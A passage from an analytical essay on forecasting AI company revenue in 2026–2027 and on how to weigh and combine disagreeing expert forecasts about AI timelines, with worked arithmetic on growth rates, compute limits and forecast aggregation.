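| Late May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion | Futurum Group |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Sacra |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic | $71 billion | Anthropic's filings |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Anthropic's filings |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors |
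| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Quarterly revenue is a check on these claims, because four times a quarter's revenue is the average run rate during that quarter. Anthropic's average run rate in the third quarter was $68 billion by this calculation, which is between its July and September figures. OpenAI's was $40 billion. If OpenAI's sales were growing steadily by 50% a quarter, its run rate at the end of September would have been √1.5 times that average, or $49 billion, which agrees with what it told investors.

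The report of nearly $70 billion is inconsistent with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. At that annual rate, OpenAI would have taken in $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than its revenue for two average months in the second quarter. Mills's sources may have used a different definition. Augment points out that some companies annualize newly signed contracts instead of revenue. A forecaster who put the $70 billion and $50 billion figures in one series would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's sales fell by 29% in two months, when they were roughly flat.

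### Money counted twice

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost. On some such sales, OpenAI counts only the $80 it receives, according to iXBT. Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue compared with companies that count only their own share.

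This is a good reason not to compare the two companies' revenue too closely, but it hardly affects measured growth. If cloud partners kept a fifth of each sale, and went from handling none of Anthropic's sales to handling half of them within a year, Anthropic's growth factor would look 11% too high. That error is small compared with the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue over a year.

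Adding up revenue along the supply chain causes a larger error. When customers pay Anthropic $100, it spends somewhat over half on computing, and the cloud company that supplies the computing may spend $30 of that on chips. The revenues of Anthropic, the cloud company and the chipmaker add up to nearly $190, but a forecaster who wants to know how much people will pay for AI should count only the $100 from customers.

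A supplier's revenue from an AI laboratory can also come from money the supplier invested in it. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, according to Mint, and both sell it computing power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers of a further $26 billion of shares alongside the IPO. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in a laboratory and the laboratory spends it on that company's chips, the chip maker's revenue rises by $1 billion without any customer buying AI.

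These purchases inflate the revenue of chip makers and cloud companies. Circular spending would inflate Anthropic's own revenue only if its investors also bought its models. Mint reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of that money were circular, and none of the previous year's revenue were, Anthropic's remaining revenue would still have grown 9.8-fold instead of 13-fold.

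The connections between the companies make a break in one company's revenue growth more likely to spread to the others. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If either company's sales stalled for long, it might have to renegotiate, and its suppliers' revenue would then fall short too. A forecaster should therefore not treat the forecasts for laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers as independent.

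### How the 2025 projections did

In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI reported that leading laboratories' revenue had been tripling each year and calculated that at this rate it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) also projected that revenue would roughly triple each year. He expected the leading AI company to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader in 2027.

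| Projection | Result | Result ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: threefold growth a year | OpenAI and Anthropic together grew about 5.6-fold in the year to Q3 2026 | 1.9 |
| Dean: $50 billion for the leading company | Anthropic had $81 billion in October | 1.6 |
| Dean's figure, applied to OpenAI | OpenAI had $50 billion in November | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's internal outlook for Q4 2026, about $62 billion | OpenAI had $50 billion in November | 0.8 |

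The projection of threefold growth was very accurate for OpenAI and very inaccurate for Anthropic. It was also based on little evidence. When Dean wrote in April 2025, OpenAI had sold ChatGPT for only two full years, 2023 and 2024. Two yearly figures give only one growth rate, so they can't show how much growth varies from year to year. OpenAI then reached almost exactly $50 billion, but a forecast can turn out to be right even when its margin of error is unknown.

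For Anthropic, extrapolating from its own single growth rate would have worked better than assuming that revenue would triple each year. Multiplying its 2024 revenue of $386 million by 9.4 twice gives $34 billion for 2026, which is too low by a factor of about 1.6. Tripling it twice gives only $3.5 billion. But we pay attention to Anthropic now because it kept growing, and a forecaster in early 2025 could not have known that it would.

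OpenAI's internal outlook was off by 20% within one quarter, even though the company sees its own sales every day. Outsiders who forecast its revenue several years ahead should expect much larger errors.

### The arithmetic ceiling

Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew tenfold every year, it would be $90 billion at the end of 2026, $900 billion in 2027, $9 trillion in 2028 and $90 trillion in 2029. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, and one company cannot collect nearly all of it, so the trend must break at some uncertain date. Revenue has nearly grown tenfold in 2026, since the October figure needs to rise only another 11% to reach $90 billion.

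If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a ceiling of X billion dollars ln(X/81) ÷ ln(g) years after the end of October 2026. The table gives the dates for ceilings of $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

| Growth per year | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Fivefold | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Threefold | February 2029 | March 2031 |
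| Twofold | June 2030 | October 2033 |

Analysts expect Amazon to sell about $830 billion of goods and services in 2026, according to El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار*. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would pass that in just over a year.

This is an unusually good argument against tenfold annual growth, because even a tenfold error in the ceiling changes the date when revenue would reach it by only a year. It is a poor argument against slower growth, because the same error changes the date by about two years if revenue triples annually and by more than three if it doubles. Even the lower ceiling is far enough away to permit several years of extraordinary growth at those rates. Like Lohn and Musser's 2022 argument about training compute, it rules out one growth rate but does not show what will replace it.

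### Companies that grew quickly before

Another way to date the slowdown is to look at how fast other companies grew once they were as large. The table, based on the companies' annual reports, counts the years from when revenue rose above $10 billion and stayed there to when it first exceeded $100 billion. Apple had already passed $10 billion in 1995, but its sales soon fell back below that level.

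| Company | Above $10 billion | Above $100 billion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 2006 | 2017 | 11 |
| Amazon | 2006 | 2015 | 9 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 2014 | 2021 | 7 |
| Apple | 2005 | 2011 | 6 |
| Nvidia | financial year 2019 | financial year 2025 | 6 |

Anthropic's annual revenue passed $10 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects that revenue to be $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the forecast for 2030 as $685 billion. If these forecasts are right, Anthropic will go from above $10 billion to above $100 billion in one year, compared with six years for the fastest companies in the table.

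Goldman Sachs's forecast that Anthropic's revenue will total $136 billion in 2027 may look reckless, but it already includes a large trend break, a sharp slowdown in growth. If the run rate starts 2027 at about $95 billion and grows steadily, it has to reach only about $190 billion by December to produce that total. The run rate would therefore roughly double in 2027, after growing about tenfold in 2026. Goldman does have a reason to be optimistic, since it was helping to sell Anthropic's shares. Before SpaceX's IPO, which it also led, it forecast that revenue at SpaceX's AI business would rise a hundredfold in five years, to $322 billion.

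Growth in yearly revenue would fall from 11-fold to 2.6-fold. A damped trend produces a drop that steep only if φ is about 0.4, the same value needed to match Wall Street's forecast of 19% capex growth for 2026. Goldman Sachs's figure for 2026 may already be too low, since Anthropic would exceed it even if sales stopped growing in October. However, Realtid notes that the bank calculates revenue differently from how Anthropic calculates its run rate, which could explain the difference.

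Nvidia is the one precedent for the later part of the forecast, though its growth is also partly a forecast. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to grow fivefold between 2027 and 2030, from $136 billion to $685 billion. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and analysts expect it to reach $700 billion in 2027, according to El Balad. That would be slightly faster growth from about the same size. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies that are buying chips to serve Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors, so both forecasts would fail if the AI boom ended early.

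The older companies show that growth at this scale is very rare, but they are a poor guide to the year it will slow. Anthropic's revenue has already grown faster than any of theirs did at the same size. A base rate from these companies would have predicted a break before 2026.

### How much customers could spend

Market size could give a lower and more useful ceiling than world output. Workers earn roughly half of world output, or somewhat over $50 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of their work and charged a fifth of what people charge for it, AI companies would have revenue of about $1 trillion a year. If it did three tenths of the work and charged half as much as people do, they would have about $7.5 trillion. These shares are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate them. If revenue tripled every year, it would grow from the lower figure to the higher one in 1.8 years.

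Anthropic's customer figures give some idea of how much room it has left to grow. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, so the number of such customers in that group can't double. But Anthropic has 11,900 customers spending that much, up from about 950 a year earlier, and only a few hundred of them are in the Fortune 500.

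Spending per customer has been more important. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year before. This makes it harder to argue that customers are losing interest, but also makes the trend fragile. No group of customers can increase its spending ninefold every year for long, and because most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, customers can cut back as quickly as they expanded.

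OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026 to win customers. A forecaster who looked only at revenue could mistake the effect of a price war for a loss of demand.

### Better models and higher sales

Some forecasters expect revenue to follow the abilities of AI models. In 2026, sales responded quickly to new releases. OpenAI's sales rose after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat for two months after users liked GPT-6.2 less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly blames Anthropic's weak third quarter on users' dislike of several of its models and on competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, after rising about 9% over the previous two months.

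All of these effects depend on how one company's models compare with another's. When a customer switches from Claude to ChatGPT, the total spent on AI may not change. In the third quarter, OpenAI's growth rose from about 18% to nearly 50% while Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%. Their combined revenue went from about $10.4 billion in the first quarter to $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third, so its growth slowed from 75% to 48%, a much smaller drop than Anthropic's. It therefore makes sense to forecast the total first and then divide it between the companies.

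The link between general progress and total revenue is much less clear. TasteVal's measure of research efficiency broke upward in December 2025, and Anthropic's revenue growth jumped in the following quarter, but the first may not have caused the second. The break came at the release of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's revenue grew by only about 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose at a fairly steady rate throughout. Even with exact knowledge of how capable models will be in 2027, a forecaster would have to guess how much more people would pay for them.

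### Computing power as a limit on revenue

The most convincing reason to expect slower growth in 2027 is the cost of serving customers. Anthropic needs computing power for every answer it sells, so

g(revenue) = g(computing costs) × g(revenue per dollar of computing).

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, to about $18.8 billion. Costs grew 4.3-fold and revenue grew 13-fold, so each dollar of computing brought in three times as much revenue as a year earlier, $1.77 instead of $0.58.

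Much of that gain came from using computing power that had previously earned very little, and the gain now seems to have stopped. Revenue per dollar of computing was about $1.8 in the first half of 2026 and about $1.7 in the third quarter. If it stays at that level, revenue can grow only as fast as spending on computing. A growth factor of 4.3 is close to the 4.6 implied by the third-quarter figures.

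Anthropic's contracts give a rough estimate of its revenue for the next year. According to The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If each dollar spent on computing brings in $1.7 of revenue, Anthropic would take in about $120 billion over that year. To reach that total, its run rate would have to grow about 2.7-fold from its September level.

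The estimate is sensitive to how much Anthropic earns from each dollar it spends. If it earned 50% more, the same contracts would support about fivefold growth. It could do that by using its chips more efficiently or by moving some of them from research to serving customers, but competition from OpenAI makes it difficult to raise prices. It can also sign more contracts, although new data centres take a year or more to build. Some of the $69.8 billion may pay for equipment that won't earn anything until later.

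The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, assumed in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. October's 14% rise is slightly below that range, at 4.9-fold if sustained for a year. To reach the middle of the range in 2027, Anthropic would need either much more computing than it has contracted for or another large increase in revenue per unit of computing.

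The research firm New Street makes a similar connection over a longer period. According to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*, the firm expects Anthropic's computing capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 in 2030, and its revenue to grow from $53 billion to $505 billion. Revenue per gigawatt would rise by about 12% a year, so most of the growth would come from added capacity. Anthropic had contracts for only 17 of the 30 gigawatts. If it got no more and earned what New Street expects per gigawatt, its revenue in 2030 would be about $290 billion.

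Lack of money seems unlikely to stop growth before then. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to use up $78.5 billion in cash between October 2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic had $131.8 billion at the end of September and raised $107.3 billion more in November.

### What would show that customers are pulling back

The computing argument concerns how much Anthropic can supply, not how much customers want, and a shortage of computing would normally keep prices up. A strong argument that demand will slow would have to show that customers as a group get less value from AI than they pay for, and estimate when they will cut their spending. Early signs would include existing customers spending less at both companies at once, or usage that stops growing even after price cuts.

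OpenAI's two flat months are not yet a sign of this kind, because Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in the first of them. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable". That is not such a sign either, because companies include these warnings whether or not they expect a slowdown, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Goldman Sachs forecasts a much sharper slowdown than either company has reported, but published accounts of the forecast don't explain why.

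The evidence therefore supports forecasting that Anthropic's revenue run rate will grow much less than tenfold in 2027, and growth between 2.7-fold and fivefold seems reasonable. A forecast that it will only double needs a further argument, either that the contracted computing capacity will arrive late or that competition will force prices down.

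## What to do when experts disagree

Goldman Sachs's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue run rate will roughly double in 2027, while the AI Futures Project assumed growth of five- to sevenfold a year. A forecaster who can't tell which is right should first check that both are predicting the same quantity, for the same date and under the same conditions. The second step is to separate disagreement about the baseline from disagreement about what will change it, and the third is to find the factual questions that divide the two sides. Averaging the forecasts makes sense only after these steps, if they still differ.

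### Check that they are forecasting the same thing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but a 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions influenced the answers too.

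Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often confuse. An AI system first gains an ability, then companies use it widely, and finally its effects appear in the economy. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

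Experts can also seem to disagree because they use the same phrase for different claims. Epoch AI found several meanings in the claim that AI scaling is "hitting a wall". One is that extra computing power no longer improves a model's ability to predict text, but Epoch AI found little public evidence for this. Another is that prediction still improves but useful abilities don't, which test results up to early 2025 didn't support either. A third, which Epoch AI accepted, is that further scaling is getting harder because of its cost and its demand for power and chips. An expert who makes the third claim can agree with one who denies the first.

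The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to overlook. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts slower growth in computing power only if AI revenue disappoints, so it does not contradict a forecaster who expects both revenue and computing power to keep rising.

The dispute between Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, and the AI Futures Project shows how the steps work. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In the same month, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for a different event, the full automation of remote work. Erdil's own forecasts also vary with the event. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median as 30 to 35 years or more for American economic growth above 5% a year, though some of that difference may be because he made the two forecasts at different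 times.

Experts can still disagree when they share a definition. In *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), three forecasters estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Erdil gave 40.

### Separate the baseline from the causes

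Two forecasters may disagree about which trend to extend or about what will happen to a given trend. In this dispute, they disagree about both.

Erdil bases his forecast on revenue. He estimates that jobs people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and roughly $20 trillion worldwide, so he treats AI revenue of $20 trillion as the point at which AI could be doing all of that work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if it kept nearly doubling every year, as it has in the past. Elsewhere in the essay he gives the time as about a decade. He puts the chance of full automation within ten years at only about 30%, because he expects growth to slow.

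The AI Futures forecasters rely more on METR's time horizons and expect growth to speed up. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the scenario's authors, discusses when time horizons become infinite. This can happen mathematically if each doubling takes less time than the last. In one version of the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years.

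In Erdil's central forecast, by contrast, the growth rate of revenue falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. The table applies both assumptions to a quantity that doubles seven times, which is nearly enough to take Nvidia's revenue from $130.5 billion in its 2025 financial year to $20 trillion.

| Assumption | First doubling | Seventh doubling | All seven |
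|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1 year | 0.5 years | 5.2 years |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 1 year | 1 year | 7 years |
| Each doubling takes 43% more time | 1 year | 8.5 years | 26 years |

Both sides therefore depart from the baseline forecast, in opposite directions, and each needs a causal argument. Most of the gap between 5 and 26 years comes from these departures rather than from the measured trend. For the same reason, correcting errors in a model may not resolve much of the disagreement. The pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the *AI 2027* timeline models in June 2025. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, accepting a few mistakes but rejecting most of the criticism.

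The choice of series matters too. Nvidia's revenue measures what companies pay for chips, and they can buy chips long before AI does anyone's job. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales tripled every year from their level in the third quarter of 2026, they would reach $20 trillion around the middle of 2031.

Erdil had some evidence that growth was already slowing. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, so its growth rate was falling. But Fortune reported that Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, which means annualised revenue had risen by about $50 billion a quarter over that year. This weakens his case for an early slowdown, but his forecast runs to about 2045 and could still be right after a few fast years. He points out that the revenue of Internet companies doubled about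 ten times in the 1990s and, by his estimate, at most twice more since then, after inflation.

### Find the cruxes

A crux is a factual question whose answer would narrow the disagreement between two forecasters. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI found one within minutes. They disagreed about whether the computing power used in the largest training runs would keep growing fivefold a year. Edelman expected slower growth because some of the past growth had come from longer training runs, and developers would not want to wait much more than three to six months for a model.

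The vague dispute about a slowdown had narrowed to two quantities that anyone with the data could check. These were how fast training runs had been getting longer and how much of a new cluster developers use for one model. Sevilla remembered runs getting about 30% longer each year, which would leave growth of 5/1.3, or 3.8-fold, once they stopped getting longer. Edelman expected only 2.5- to threefold growth, which implies that runs had been getting 1.7 to 2 times as long each year. On cluster use, Edelman pointed out that xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000, and Sevilla moved some way towards Edelman's view.

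The cruxes between Erdil and the AI Futures authors are harder to measure.

| Question | Erdil | AI Futures authors | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will growth slow as AI revenue gets larger? | Yes, as in earlier booms | Not before AI transforms research | Revenue that still doubles yearly once it is in the trillions |
| Can AI speed up its own development without much more hardware? | Probably not | Yes | Much faster progress in algorithms at a laboratory whose computing power has barely grown |
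| How much computing power does AI need to do a person's job? | At first, at least as much as a human brain | Much less | The cost of AI on long, varied tasks compared with a worker's pay |

The second question probably matters most. In comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo argues that a company that has had a popular, working AI assistant for two years should be able to build a better one that dramatically speeds up its research. Erdil replies that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work and that experiments need computing power and data. He adds that many software improvements work only on large systems, so software progress would slow if hardware progress did. He admits that these arguments are not very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the stock of computing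 power no more than doubles.

That is a usable test, because computing power that grows fourfold a year takes six months to double. Measuring how much research AI does would be a weaker test because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, laboratories may need more and more automation just to maintain their current pace. Only the laboratories have the best data on AI's share of the research, such as records of whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code.

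Erdil's third argument depends on a forecast of computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so all human brains together perform nearly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth of that. He calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy ten times the computing power of all human brains. But Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power had been tripling each year. If that continues, it will match all human brains in ln(2,000) ÷ ln(3) = 6.9 years, around the end of 2031. The argument supports a date in the 2040s only if growth in computing power slows greatly, so using it as evidence of a slowdown is circular.

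One of his supporting facts has also changed. In 2025, AI companies earned roughly $10,000 a year for each top-end chip. That figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing has since tripled, though Anthropic is only one company.

### Agree on the test beforehand

Kokotajlo and Erdil tried to turn their disagreement into a bet, which Kokotajlo describes in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but does not write code. He thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of them for him within 4 years, and by his account Erdil thought this would probably take more than 15. If AI could do this within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and if it could not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

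Kokotajlo and Erdil did not give exact probabilities, but suppose Kokotajlo gave the event a 70% chance of happening in the first four years and Erdil gave it 15%. Someone who initially thought each equally likely to be right would then give Kokotajlo's view a probability of 82% if the event happened in that time, since 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15) = 0.82, and 26% if it did not, since 0.30/(0.30 + 0.85) = 0.26.

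By late 2026, events seem to favour Kokotajlo on this question. In the TasteVal study, an AI system wrote and ran all the code, though only for tasks that are easy to score. But a crux can stop being useful if one side's argument changes before the answer is known, and this result would not settle the dispute about remote work. By 2025, Erdil had already accepted that AI was relatively good at coding, and he doubted that it would progress as quickly at everything else.

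Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra had expected that, by the end of 2024, AI would be able to book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. It couldn't, and she counted this as some evidence for a later date. Kokotajlo hardly changed his mind, because he had expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. Meanwhile, AI was improving on programming tests about twice as fast as Cotra had expected. She wrote that if the assistants had arrived as well, her forecast would have matched his.

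Experts may not keep to forecasts they made in advance. During the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo described several stages of AI progress, and the participants said how likely human-level AI would be soon after each. In the fourth stage, millions of people treat an AI agent as a co-worker. According to a later commenter, Kokotajlo's answer implied a 90% chance within about two and a half years of that stage, Cotra's 75% and Erdil's 30%. Kokotajlo later wrote that AI had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late. The commenter thought that all three now gave lower probabilities than they had stated, and questioned whether people who don't write code were using AI in this way. A stricter definition of the stage would have made it harder to avoid updating.

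Still, the two sides have moved closer. Erdil's median for remote work went from 40 years to 30, partly because of revenue, and then in April 2025 to about 20. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The gap shrank from 36 years to about 15, mostly because Erdil shortened his forecast, although the two later forecasts do not use exactly the same definition. Kokotajlo has since run similar exercises with other people, who said that writing out their own median scenario helped them more than the discussion did.

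### What expert panels can add

Panels complete the first step by collecting many forecasts on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, along with a group of superforecasters.

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition is demanding, since AI must do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these years assume that agreement, someone who accepts both of the experts' medians gives AGI by 2050 a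 probability of only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts' forecasts vary widely around the medians. Sarma and colleagues report that in the panel's 2025 results, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. The odds differ by a factor of ten, so moving someone from the lower figure to the higher one would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten.

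Some older forecasts can now be compared with results. In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts how AI would score on three tests by mid-2025 and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. FRI found that experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25% and superforecasters 10%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, underestimated it more.

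In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI says recent benchmark performance suggests that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster could reasonably move the panel's dates for test results earlier. Adjusting the panel's forecasts about jobs or the economy would need separate evidence, because AI can pass a test long before it changes how people work.

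Sarma and colleagues describe panel results on AI's abilities and its effects on society, but none on AI compute spending, capex or AI companies' revenue. The closest question, from METR's August 2025 study, is about much faster growth in effective compute.

Discussion between the groups has produced little agreement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate. FRI then ran a smaller, more focused project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the other's was 0.12%. The groups looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best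 questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

That result is discouraging, but catastrophe by 2100 is an extreme case because hardly anything that happens by 2030 could settle it. People who disagree about how much will be spent on AI in 2028 will know the answer by early 2029, and quarterly accounts will narrow the range before then.

### Combine what remains

Suppose three experts have been through these steps and still give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% for a trend break. A forecaster can combine them in several ways. The mean is 40% and the median is 30%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert the probabilities to odds of 1/9, 3/7 and 4, multiply them, take the cube root, and convert back:

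(1/9 × 3/7 × 4)^(1/3) = 0.575, and 0.575/1.575 = 37%

The rules give similar answers here, but they react very differently to an extreme forecast. The last column replaces the 10% with 0.1%.

| Rule | 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.1%, 30%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 37% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 11% |

Each rule suits a different situation. The mean is right if exactly one expert has the correct model and the forecaster has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence, because it is consistent with how Bayes' rule multiplies odds. If all three experts learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined odds also triple, so updating before combining gives the same result as updating after. The median is safest if one expert may have misunderstood the question or be exaggerating.

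Research on forecasting generally favours combining several forecasts over choosing one expert, and simple rules for combining them are hard to beat. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää and colleagues tested such rules on forecasts from more than 1,300 people across 69 geopolitical questions. The best-performing rule was to take the geometric mean of the odds and then move the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have separate information. If three people each reach 80% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one person's evidence does.

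AI forecasters mostly read the same company accounts and METR charts, and each other's work, so moving their combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% would probably make it overconfident. For a small group of AI experts, the plain geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default, with the median as a check. If the two are far apart, someone's forecast is extreme, and it is worth asking why before using either.

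Forecasters with better records should get more weight only when luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If one person is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and another about 60%, it takes roughly 180 independent questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. The questions must also resemble the new one. No forecast of AGI has come true or failed in a way that would allow such a comparison, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts relative to superforecasters on this subject. They also cite a study of 95 AI predictions in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

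Records of spending forecasts are better but still short. Analysts' forecasts of capex growth were too low three years in a row, all within one boom. That is a good reason to trust their 2028 figure less, but it is not enough evidence to calculate a precise correction. Equal weights are a sensible default until there is more evidence.

### When not to average

Suppose that five of ten experts expect AI spending to reach $1.96 trillion in 2028 because they think growth will continue, and five expect $1.1 trillion because they think investors will stop lending. The average is $1.53 trillion, which none of them expects. A chipmaker that builds capacity for $1.53 trillion in spending will have too little if growth continues and far too much if investors stop lending.

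When expert forecasts fall into two clusters, the experts usually disagree about a single important question. The forecaster should report both clusters, the share of experts in each, and the question that divides them. A reader who later learns the answer can then discard the cluster based on the wrong answer, which would be impossible if the forecaster had reported only an average.

Someone who has to place a single bet on whether a break will happen needs one probability, and averaging the experts' forecasts is fine for that. But the average should appear alongside the full spread of forecasts.

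### Who benefits from a forecast

Most people who know a lot about AI spending have a reason to want others to believe a particular forecast. Banks earn fees from selling shares and bonds, as Goldman Sachs was doing when it forecast Anthropic's revenue. Chip sellers want customers to order early and suppliers to expand. AI laboratories need investors to believe that much larger models will pay for themselves. Campaigners for stricter rules get more attention if dangerous AI seems close, and opponents of those rules benefit if it seems far away.

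Large investments do not remove this problem, although people often treat capital spending as an honest signal because companies are risking their own money. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims are not independent evidence. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a competitor, even if it doubts the returns.

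Interests can affect data as well as opinions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

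Most people with inside knowledge also have an interest in the outcome, so the weight given to their forecasts should depend on how likely they would be to make the same forecast if it were false. A bank selling a company's shares will probably predict strong growth either way, so its prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A forecast against the forecaster's interest is stronger evidence. For example, Oracle's announcement that its capital spending will peak is more informative than another company's promise of growth, although Oracle also had a reason to reassure its lenders.

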